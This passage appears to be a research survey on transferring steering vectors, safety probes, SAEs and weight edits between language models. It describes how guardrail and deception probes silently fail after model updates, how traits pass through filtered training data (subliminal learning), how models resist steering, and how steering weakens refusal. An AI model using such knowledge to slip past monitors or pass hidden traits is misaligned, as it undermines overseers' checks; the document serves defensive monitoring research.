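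The texts used for fitting may matter more. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on questions about common misconceptions and applied them to school mathematics, where R² fell to −3.83. When they fitted on mathematics and applied the maps to the misconception questions, R² fell to −1.73. They conclude that the two subjects occupy separate parts of activation space, but a shift in the average activation could also produce a negative R² while leaving the translated direction accurate. The practical lesson is to fit maps on varied text, including the kind of text the vector will be used on.

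Armstrong and colleagues also tested behaviour, but instead of using steering vectors, they replaced a small model's activation with the translated activation of a larger model that had answered the same question correctly. This corrected 14% to 50% of the small model's errors on the misconception questions. Each figure is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strength, so it is probably too optimistic. A map's accuracy in predicting activations was almost unrelated to the number of errors it corrected (correlation −0.07). The best strength depended on the receiving model, and the model easiest to correct on misconceptions was the hardest to correct on mathematics.

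*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* uses a more flexible map, which builds each receiver layer's activations from a mixture of source layers. Across 42 ordered pairs of models from three families, this matched activations better than pairing layers one to one. However, the mixture depends on the text and the map is nonlinear, so a steering vector no longer has a single translation. The same steering vector can produce a large change in the receiver's activations on one text and a small change on another.

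Steering vectors translated between model families do not clearly outperform native ones. Pinto summarises an experiment by Agarwal (2026) that covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models and used the best positive steering strength for each pair. Translated vectors had a success rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of translation was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

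## Do probes and weight edits transfer as well as steering vectors?

Probes often transfer better than steering vectors if their alarm thresholds are reset. A transferred probe usually still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, but at its old threshold it can raise many times the intended number of false alarms. Weight edits are the hardest to transfer. The most promising results between models of different sizes come from transferring an edit's effect on the activations instead of the weight changes themselves.

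### Why a probe needs a different translation

Suppose that an alignment map relates two models of equal width exactly, so that h_R = A h_S. A steering vector v becomes Av, as shown earlier. A translated probe, however, should give each text the same score as before:

w_R·h_R = w_S·h_S

Replacing h_R with A h_S turns the left side into (Aᵀw_R)·h_S. The two sides agree for every activation only if Aᵀw_R = w_S, which gives

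w_R = (A⁻¹)ᵀ w_S.

For example, let A = diag(1, 10), so that the second coordinate is ten times larger in the receiver. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), because its second entry has to scale with the coordinate. The probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1), because its second weight has to cancel that scaling. An activation of (2, 3) scores 2 + 3 = 5 in the source. In the receiver it becomes (2, 30) and scores 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5. A researcher who translated the probe like a steering vector would get a score of 2 + 10 × 30 = 302.

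The two rules give the same result when A is a rotation. They differ when the map stretches some directions more than others.

The map's offset p also matters more for a probe. It cancels out of a steering vector, but if h_R = A h_S + p, the probe's bias has to change to

b_R = b_S − w_R·p.

Leaving out this correction adds the same amount to every score. The ranking stays the same, but texts cross the threshold.

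If the models have different widths, A has no inverse. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a second map in the opposite direction, h_S ≈ B h_R + q, and letting the original probe read the result:

w_S·(B h_R + q) + b_S = (Bᵀw_S)·h_R + (w_S·q + b_S)

The new weights are therefore Bᵀw_S, with no matrix inversion needed. A backward map also makes sense for models of equal width, because inverting a fitted matrix magnifies its errors in the directions it shrinks.

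### The model-stitching study

Chen and colleagues trained the two maps together on general web text. They penalised the error in each direction and the error after a round trip, so that each map would roughly undo the other. They paired a fixed layer of the smaller model with the layer of the larger model that had the strongest linear relation to it.

The probe experiments transferred from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, using eight classification datasets. A probe trained on the smaller model's activations and applied to the larger model through the backward map was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Other probes used only 1 to 50 SAE features. Without retraining, these beat probes on random features for most datasets but did poorly on those about code and language. Retraining them on the same transferred features brought their performance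 close to that of probes built on the larger model's own SAE. The map had therefore preserved most of the information, even where the probes' original weights no longer used it well.

An SAE needs both translation rules, because its encoder detects features as a probe does and its decoder writes them back much as a steering vector does. Chen and colleagues used the backward map for the encoder and the forward map for the decoder. Before any further training, the transferred SAEs left 52% of the variance unexplained in the larger Pythia model and 39% in GPT-2 medium, compared with 17% and 11% for the original SAEs in the smaller models.

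The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than a random start. This includes the compute for fitting the maps, which is about 1% of a full SAE training run. But the saving depends on already having the smaller model's SAE, because training one takes about two thirds as much compute as training the larger model's SAE, which is more than the method saves. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take as much compute as the method saves.

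The Bulgarian and Czech failures described earlier come from the steering test, which used 20 European languages and two Gemma-2 models. Chen and colleagues computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts, one in English and one in the target language. They then set the activation's component along the vector to its average on text in the target language. They measured this average separately in the receiver, so the test did not transfer a steering strength. The table shows the average share of responses in the target language. Without steering, the share was at most 1% for every language.

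| Receiver | Native vectors | Translated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, all 20 languages | 54% | 29% |
| Gemma-2 9B, all 20 languages | 32% | 22% |
| Gemma-2 9B, 11 languages | 54% | 18% |

The last row excludes nine languages whose native results look suspicious. In the larger model, the native vectors scored 9% or less on all nine and 17% to 87% on the other eleven. The nine are consecutive when sorted by language code, from French to Romanian, and the native vectors scored 23% to 83% on them in the smaller model, so a fault in the experiment seems more likely than a real weakness of the larger model. Without these nine, translated vectors kept about a third of the native effect in the larger model, compared with about half in the smaller one.

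The results also varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. In the larger model, translated vectors produced German 83% of the time and French 69% of the time, but they scored 4% or less for 12 of the 20 languages. Chen and colleagues found a similar split among SAE features in GPT-2. Features related to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features related to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Safety concepts mostly concern meaning, so a particular safety direction may transfer badly even when the average result is good.

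Probes did better than steering vectors in this study, although the two tests used different models and tasks. A plausible reason is that a probe only has to separate two groups of texts, while a steering vector also has to make the receiver's later layers respond in the right way.

### The threshold is the probe's dose

A probe's threshold, like a steering coefficient, is set on its own scale, so the same value can mean something different in another model.

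AUROC, the usual measure of a probe, depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a change that makes a fixed threshold flag more harmless texts on a new model. Suppose the scores of harmless texts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If a new model adds 1.3 to the score of every text, harmful or harmless, AUROC stays the same, but the probe now flags about 15% of harmless texts. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises to 1.5, the probe flags about 6%.

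Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens when developers replace a model with a newer version. They trained each probe on 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then swapped the model without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 tests of 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

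| Update | False alarms after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

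In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table averages the ratio over many random splits of the data, so it shows slightly more than 15. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, but only because it flagged more of everything. Users would notice the extra false alarms. At one layer of the same model, the probe flagged 48% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, up from 5%.

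The last row is more worrying because the probe missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts after the update and raised fewer false alarms to draw attention to the problem.

Eight of the nine tests in the first group of updates had a large change, compared with three of nine in the second. Most updates in the first group turn a base model into a chat model, while nearly all in the second start from models already trained to follow instructions. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the gap.

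In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the probe's false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, so a safety probe is most likely to need rechecking just after a safety update.

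### Resetting the threshold with harmless texts

The false-alarm rate depends only on harmless texts, so a developer can restore it without any examples of harm:

1. Keep a set of harmless prompts that resemble normal use.
2. Run them through the new model and score them with the probe.
3. Set the threshold so that the desired share of them scores at or above it.

With 1,000 prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim tried this on the nine tests in their first group, and average false-alarm rates returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

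Those are averages over many random draws, and a single reset is less precise. A threshold based on ten scores can easily give a true rate from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. The stored prompts also have to come from the same kind of traffic that the probe will run on, and nobody should be able to tamper with them.

Resetting the threshold does not restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. Measuring this loss requires labelled harmful prompts.

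A probe translated with an alignment map still needs its threshold reset, even if the map is good. Duan found that mapping an updated model's activations back to the old ones, without labels, repaired every outdated probe that needed repair, but judged the repairs by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim applied such maps with the threshold unchanged. A ridge-regression map left the false-alarm rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and a rotation did so in 13 of 27. One likely reason is that regression shrinks whatever it cannot predict, which changes the spread of the scores.

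These results come from models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the updates did not change the models' width. The same reset should work for a probe translated to a larger model, because the reset uses only the receiver's scores on harmless texts. The reset cannot help if the probe no longer ranks harmful texts above harmless ones.

### Reusing safety probes

How well a probe still ranks inputs after a model update depends on what it detects. In Duan's tests, probes for private information became outdated most often, while probes for refusal were comparatively stable. Fine-tuning can therefore change a behaviour without making the probe for it outdated.

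In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested a deception probe on three small models from different families (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B). The models either answered factual questions honestly or gave false answers as part of a role-play. Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to 48 shared prompts, as in the anchor method, and trained the probe on one model at a time. On the other models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.933. The average was 0.821 when Nyoma trained the probe on role-play lies and tested it on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse.

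Part of this success may come from the prompts, since the role-play instructions were longer than the plain questions. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer fell sharply for pairs involving Phi-3, in one case from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means that the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The padding itself may have disturbed Phi-3, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The study used only 24 facts, and the models lied on instruction, so it is weak evidence that deception probes work across families in real use.

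Nyoma also tried to steer Qwen2.5-1.5B with the deception direction. Subtracting it did not restore a correct answer in any of eight cases, and adding it produced incoherent or uncertain text instead of plausible lies. A direction that is good for detection may therefore be useless for control, even within a single model.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used anchor coordinates to predict whether another model's solution to a math problem would be correct. The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.780, about the same as ordinary probes trained on each target model (0.779). On factual questions, however, transferred probes performed close to chance for Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well.

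Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, train Google's misuse probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the probes monitor. They choose the threshold on separate validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. In one version, the probe classifies the clear cases alone and passes the uncertain ones, which score between two thresholds and make up about 8% of the total, to a language model.

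Retraining is often practical for probes of this kind because they classify the user's request. The label "this prompt asks for help with a cyberattack" stays correct whichever model receives the prompt, so a developer can run the same labelled prompts through a new model and train a new probe for it. Transfer saves more work when the label depends on the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is lying or about to make a mistake, because the developer would otherwise have to collect and label new responses. Transfer could also help when training is expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long inputs raised the cost more than tenfold.

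### Moving a weight edit

As with a steering vector, a developer can either repeat the method on the new model or move the finished result. Repeating a locate-and-edit method means finding the layers responsible for a behaviour in the new model and calculating a new weight change there. Moving the result means carrying over the original weight change, ΔW, or the adapter that contains it.

The simplest LoRA adapter shows what moving it would require. It has the form ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so its effect on an activation is

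ΔW h = (a·h)b.

The adapter computes a score a·h, as a probe does, and then adds the vector b in proportion to the score, as steering does. Under an exact map A, a therefore follows the probe rule and b follows the steering rule. Together they give

ΔW_R = A ΔW A⁻¹.

With A = diag(1, 10) and a = b = (1, 1), the adapter adds (5, 5) to the source activation (2, 3). The translated adapter adds (5, 50) to the receiver's activation (2, 30), which is the same change in the receiver's coordinates.

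This formula applies only to a matrix that reads from the residual stream and writes directly back to it. Most matrices in a transformer do just one of these. The first matrix of an MLP, for example, reads from the stream but writes to hidden units inside the MLP, and a map between the two models' streams doesn't show how those units correspond. Chen and colleagues suggest that their maps could transfer LoRA adapters, but did not test this. Sweeney's successful transfers, described earlier, involved models that shared coordinates or differed by a known reshuffling.

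### Moving the effect of an edit instead

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Master Key Hypothesis* that adding the weight difference between two models to a third usually requires compatible architectures, or else pruning or further training. Adding the difference between two models' output scores works even when the models' weights have different shapes, but the receiving model must use the same tokenizer and the source models must run alongside it for every token. The paper avoids these problems by treating post-training as a shift in activations.

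Their method, UNLOCK, runs the same questions through a source model before and after post-training and averages the differences in activations. It then translates this average with a low-rank linear map, fitted between the source and the receiver in their untrained forms. At every layer of the receiver, it scales the activation h and the translated vector v to length one, adds them, and restores the original length:

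h ← ‖h‖ · (ĥ + αv̂) / ‖ĥ + αv̂‖

Here α is a fraction of the activation's norm. Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned α, the size of the map and other settings on separate development questions, so the experiment does not show that a strength transfers.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, calculated from the published scores. Each vector came from either a few questions of the same kind as the test or many questions of another kind, and the table uses whichever did better on average.

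| Source → receiver | Receiver's base model | With translated vector | Post-trained receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B → 14B | 50.9% | 57.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3 14B → 4B | 42.7% | 47.0% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3 3B → 8B | 41.9% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| Ministral-3 8B → 3B | 39.3% | 42.0% | 53.4% |

In the first row, the translated vector did better than post-training, but the post-trained 14-billion-parameter model scored lower than the post-trained 4-billion one, which suggests that the test did not capture the larger model's full ability. In the other three rows, the translated vector recovered about a fifth to a quarter of the benefit of post-training.

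The receiving model's existing abilities seem to limit the gain. In another experiment, the vector represented the difference between a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking only for an answer. Moving it from Gemma-2 2B to 9B raised the larger model's accuracy on school mathematics from 3.0% to 60.1%, close to the 66.6% it reached with a step-by-step prompt. Transfer from 9B to 2B raised accuracy only from 5.8% to 9.5%, but the smaller model reached just 13.3% even with a step-by-step prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that their method can bring out an ability the model has but isn't using, but cannot add a new one.

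The same limit would probably apply to safety training. A translated vector might make a receiving model that already recognises harmful requests refuse them more consistently, but it is unlikely to enable the model to recognise a new kind of harm. This is a guess, because these experiments covered only reasoning.

### A trait that training data carry only within one model

A change can also pass from one model to another through training data. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait generates text unrelated to that trait, and a student model picks up the trait by training on the text. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence with a recognisable link to cats, used LoRA to train students on 10,000 of the remaining sequences,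 and asked each student for its favourite animal in 50 ways.

| Student | Answered "cat" before training | Answered "cat" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher's own model | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The preference passed to a copy of the same model but not to other sizes, where the changes ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. It also did not pass between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction, for cats, dogs or tigers.

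Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a steering vector. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and training gives the student a similar shift. Removing that shift from the trained student eliminated more than half of its preference for cats. Preferences for animals whose vectors could not steer the original model generally did not transfer to the student.

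Blank and colleagues explain the failure of transfer between different models by dividing a vector's effects into two kinds. Some relate to its meaning, such as mentioning cats, and others are quirks of one model, such as making certain numbers slightly more likely. Filtering removes the first kind from the training data. A student with the teacher's original weights has the same quirks, so adopting the vector helps it predict the teacher's numbers. The vector doesn't help a different model predict them. When the researchers steered OLMo with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting the number sequences that Qwen had produced with the same traits.

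This is consistent with the successful transfers between sizes, because an alignment map can match directions that number sequences cannot. But it suggests that a translated vector may have the intended effect in the receiver and different side effects. So testing a vector's side effects on the source is a poor substitute for testing them on the receiver.

A steering vector also can't capture everything a weight edit can. *Beyond Owls* (2026) passed on more complex abilities in the same way, including counting letters. The best steering vector raised accuracy on that task from 27.3% to 48.8%, while training on the teacher's unrelated data raised it to as much as 59.8%. A fixed vector makes the same change for every input, but an adapter's change can depend on the input, so replacing an adapter with a vector may lose part of its effect.

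## Does a method that works on one model work when repeated on another?

Repeating a method on another model often works, but not reliably enough to skip testing. When researchers derive a new vector on each model, a poor alignment map can't explain a failure. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) applied the same difference-of-means recipe to 67 behaviours in three models. The vectors shifted the target behaviour as intended for 52 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the failed vectors might have worked at another layer, since the study used only one layer per model.

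### Are larger models harder to steer?

The usual evidence that steering works best at a similar relative depth in models of different sizes comes from *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each test question offered two answers to a harmful request, one refusing and one complying. The researchers derived a refusal vector at every layer, added or subtracted it at one layer at a time, and measured the change in how often the model chose to refuse. The vector worked best at about 40% of each model's depth.

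The largest effect at any layer shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues fitted this curve to it:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters, apparently in billions. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so it would pass through almost any three points where the effect falls as models get larger. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the formula is right.

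The curve also falls sharply at first and then almost levels off. It gives a peak effect of 0.208 at 7 billion parameters, 0.091 at 13 billion and 0.081 at 70 billion, so about 92% of the drop comes between the two smaller models.

Ali and colleagues did not match the strength of the intervention across model sizes. They scaled each vector to the average length of the differences between paired activations, not to the length of the residual stream, so the intervention may have been relatively weaker in the largest model. They suggest testing stronger vectors in a follow-up experiment.

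How much the models already refused may also matter. Subtracting the vector had more effect than adding it at all three sizes, which Ali and colleagues attribute to safety training having already brought refusal close to its maximum. If the larger models started closer to that maximum, adding the vector would have had less room to increase refusal. Ali and colleagues prefer to explain the decline by the additional computation in a larger model, which they think outweighs the vector's effect, but they did not test this.

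### Newer evidence on size

Wu and colleagues steered 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters, setting the steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. They measured how much a vector for a concept such as Paris raised the log-probability of words about Paris relative to words about a control concept such as Tokyo.

| Family | Average effect, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
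| Qwen3 | 9.4 (0.6B), 17.2 (1.7B), 6.9 (4B), 13.2 (8B), 13.1 (14B), 4.9 (32B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 11.0 (1B), 13.1 (3B), 11.0 (8B), 4.5 (70B) |
| Gemma 2 | 21.0 (9B), 22.9 (27B) |

Steering worked at every size, but the largest Qwen3 and Llama models had the weakest effects in their families. This may be because Wu and colleagues searched fewer layers and strengths in models above 14 billion parameters. Across the five smaller Qwen3 models, which they searched more finely, the effect rose by an estimated 0.31 per doubling of size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). This range is consistent with anything from a slight decline to a moderate rise.

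Most of the concepts tested were also probably easier than safety traits. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects but 7.5 for abstract ideas such as freedom.

The strongest recent evidence for a decline comes from Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards four kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy, to produce training data for safety classifiers. They derived the steering vectors in four ways and gave the responses a combined score for steering success, coherence and variety. The smaller model scored significantly higher in 8 of the 16 pairings of behaviour and method, and the larger one in 2.

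However, Deshpande and colleagues used the same ten coefficients for both models and steered every layer. A deeper model is therefore steered at more points, and the same coefficient may be larger or smaller relative to its residual stream. Steering worked better on the smaller model over that range of coefficients, but the smaller model may not be easier to steer when each model is at its best setting.

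By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering had a larger average effect in larger Pythia models. It tested models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 23 groups of concepts. The number of groups it classed as steerable rose from 5 to 9, and the average effect grew about 3.4-fold, though both levelled off above 2.8 billion parameters. The growth in the average effect is the more direct evidence, because the classification relied on a score that predicts steering success.

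Some comparisons between methods also hold across sizes. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that training steering vectors on preferred and rejected responses beat two other training objectives in four sizes of Gemma. *CircuitSteer* applied its method to Qwen3.5-27B without changing the settings for finding related features in different layers. The method reduced toxicity more than its competitors at three of four steering strengths, with little loss of fluency. Because the experiment tested a range of strengths, it doesn't show that the same strength suits both models.

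Together, these studies do not establish a general decline with size. The two that report a decline, for Llama 2 and OLMo-2, are also the only two that did not match the dose.

### Resistance to steering

A large model might also counteract steering while it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question, for example towards cookery terms in an answer about organising closets. Sometimes a model went off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued.

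The researchers set the strength separately for each vector, aiming for first attempts that scored an average of 30 out of 100. Matching vectors by their effect is fairer than using the same coefficient for all of them. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The success rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

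Several controls tested whether this was a quirk of the experiment.

| Control | Result | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | No restarts in 7,892 responses | Models restart on these questions anyway |
| Four other judge models | All found the most restarts in Llama-3.3-70B | The original judge was unusual |
| Vectors from Wikipedia articles instead of SAE features | 3.6% successful restarts | Only SAE features cause restarts |
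| 20 new questions | 5.0% successful restarts | The original questions were unusual |
| Removing 26 features linked to self-correction | 2.8% successful restarts | These features play no part |
| Removing 26 similar but randomly chosen features | 4.2% successful restarts | Removing any active features reduces restarts |

In another control, the researchers tested whether the model has to detect the steering itself in order to restart. They copied the off-topic beginnings of steered responses and had an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continue them. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model restarted on the same questions only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts helped. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes recovery worse.

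Recent on-topic text might explain why the answer stays on topic after a restart. To test this, the researchers scored the relevance of steered text, which averaged 8.7 with no special opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering, and 54.5 after a real self-correction. They conclude that on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. This may understate the role of on-topic text, because they used 447 self-corrections that had succeeded but did not select the other openings for success.

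The evidence comparing model sizes is weaker than the evidence that resistance exists. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B at 41% of its depth and Llama-3.1-8B at 59%. They chose the earlier layer in the larger model because it gave clearer self-correction, but steering earlier also leaves more layers to counteract the steering. The models also differ in training, and the study counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a model that gradually returned to the question.

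A steered model's correction is more like a reflex, such as the heart beating faster when a drug lowers blood pressure, than like drug tolerance. Tolerance develops when repeated doses change the body, for example by reducing its number of receptors. Steering does not change the model's weights, and the correction happens within a single response and does not carry over to the next conversation. It therefore gives no reason to expect steering to wear off with use, but a test that covers only the first few sentences of each response could miss a later recovery.

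It is also unknown whether models resist steering towards refusal or honesty. The researchers excluded abstract features because models have trouble recognising steering towards them as abnormal, so models might resist safety vectors less than they resist steering towards cookery terms.

### Methods that fail in other families

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. All three methods rely on assumptions about how models work internally, though none is ordinary difference-of-means steering.

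The first, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual. It reads a next-token prediction from an earlier layer as well as from the last one, then scores each plausible token by

log(q_last / q_early),

where q is the token's probability at that layer. Tokens whose probability grew most between the two layers score highest. The original study tested DoLa only on the first generation of Llama models.

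Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. The table shows accuracy without and with DoLa on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and on FACTOR, which asks for the factual continuation of a news text. The results use the best settings they found for each model.

| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% → 32% | 58% → 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 72% → 73% |
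| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 51% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 69% → 68% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 67% → 67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 82% → 82% |

Only Llama 1 improved clearly on both tests, but part of its published gain came from a scoring error. The original study treated the log-ratios as log-probabilities without rescaling them, which can favour longer or shorter answers. Correcting this cut the gain on one version of TruthfulQA from 23 points to 11.

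DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. Da Silva and colleagues checked this by tracking the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. In the models they highlight, both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer. Comparing the last layer with an early one therefore reveals little about which answer is right.

The other two methods are meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer), recorded while the model works from examples. Researchers add this vector to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation recorded after a prompt with five examples, and researchers use it to replace the residual stream at one layer.

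Da Silva and colleagues used eleven word tasks and compared each result with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model–task pairs that reached each fraction of that accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
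| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Tuning the strength and the number of heads more than doubled the share of function vectors that reached 90%. Many apparent failures therefore came from reusing settings that suited another model. But almost a quarter of the combinations stayed below half the five-example accuracy even after tuning. The tuned figures are also inflated, because the researchers kept the best of many settings on small test sets.

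Function vectors are based on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. This was false for Mistral 7B v0.3 on the capitals task, where the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and kept improving up to 512. Both methods also require a layer where the vector has an effect. Some models had no such layer, and the best layer varied widely among the rest.

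Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that explained which models failed. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, so size was not the obstacle for that method.

### Vectors that work in reverse

A vector can identify a trait accurately and still push behaviour in the wrong direction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) looked for such cases in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They covered five traits: refusal, truthfulness, short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and willingness to accept correction. They steered the outputs of individual attention heads and considered only vectors that were good at separating examples with the trait from examples without it.

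The researchers found reversed vectors for every trait in every model they tested. For example, one Qwen vector detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding it steadily reduced wealth-seeking answers. The researchers searched for these cases deliberately, so the study does not show how common such vectors are. It also does not cover vectors for the whole residual stream.

Their test for reversal does not require the model to write anything. They steer one head and check whether later heads that also detect the trait register more of it or less. For a later head with activation a and trait vector u, the response is

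response = mean[(a_steered − a_unsteered)·u] / SD(a_unsteered·u).

They calculate how this response changes with steering strength and average the result over the later heads. A negative average suggests that the vector works in reverse. The sign was correct for 81% of the 90 vectors, half of which were reversed.

Torop and colleagues used the test to improve a method that steers several heads at once. Flipping the heads with negative averages improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. All three exceptions were in Qwen. A researcher who repeats this kind of method on a new model should therefore check the sign again, even if the vector is an excellent detector.

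### Effects that depend on the prompt

Steering can also work on average but fail on many prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) derived vectors from several types of prompt. They all had the intended effect on average, but 29% to 43% of test examples moved in the opposite direction. In the six least steerable datasets, around half did.

An average score can easily hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. If steering raises the score by 2 on 65% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 35%, the average rises by 0.95. Flipping the vector would not help, because steering would then work on the 35% and backfire on the 65%.

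Researchers can get some indication of whether a steering vector will work before they test it. Each pair of training examples gives one difference in activations, and the paper found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. But Bas and Novak found that measures of how well a vector separates its two sets of examples did not predict success across their 50 behaviours. Researchers can use such measures to help decide which vectors to test first, but they still need to run the tests.

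### Side effects

A method repeated on a new model may produce the intended change but have different side effects. Ong and colleagues steered each of 67 behaviours and measured how the other 66 changed on a four-point scale. They found a significant effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steering vector. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

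Much of this came from one shared pattern, in which many vectors made responses more elaborate or more terse. This pattern explained about 64% of the variance in all three models. Effects on safety behaviours were less consistent between the Gemma and Qwen families, so a side-effect test on one model is weak evidence about the safety of the same method on another.

The main safety concern is that steering can weaken refusal. Earlier studies found that steering towards harmless goals, such as a particular style, could make models refuse harmful requests less often. A common precaution is to measure the cosine similarity between the new vector and the model's refusal vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites work in which this similarity predicted the loss of safety, but in the three models Ong and colleagues tested, it did not predict the effect on refusal.

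Cosine similarity cannot fully account for side effects, because it is the same in both directions and side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

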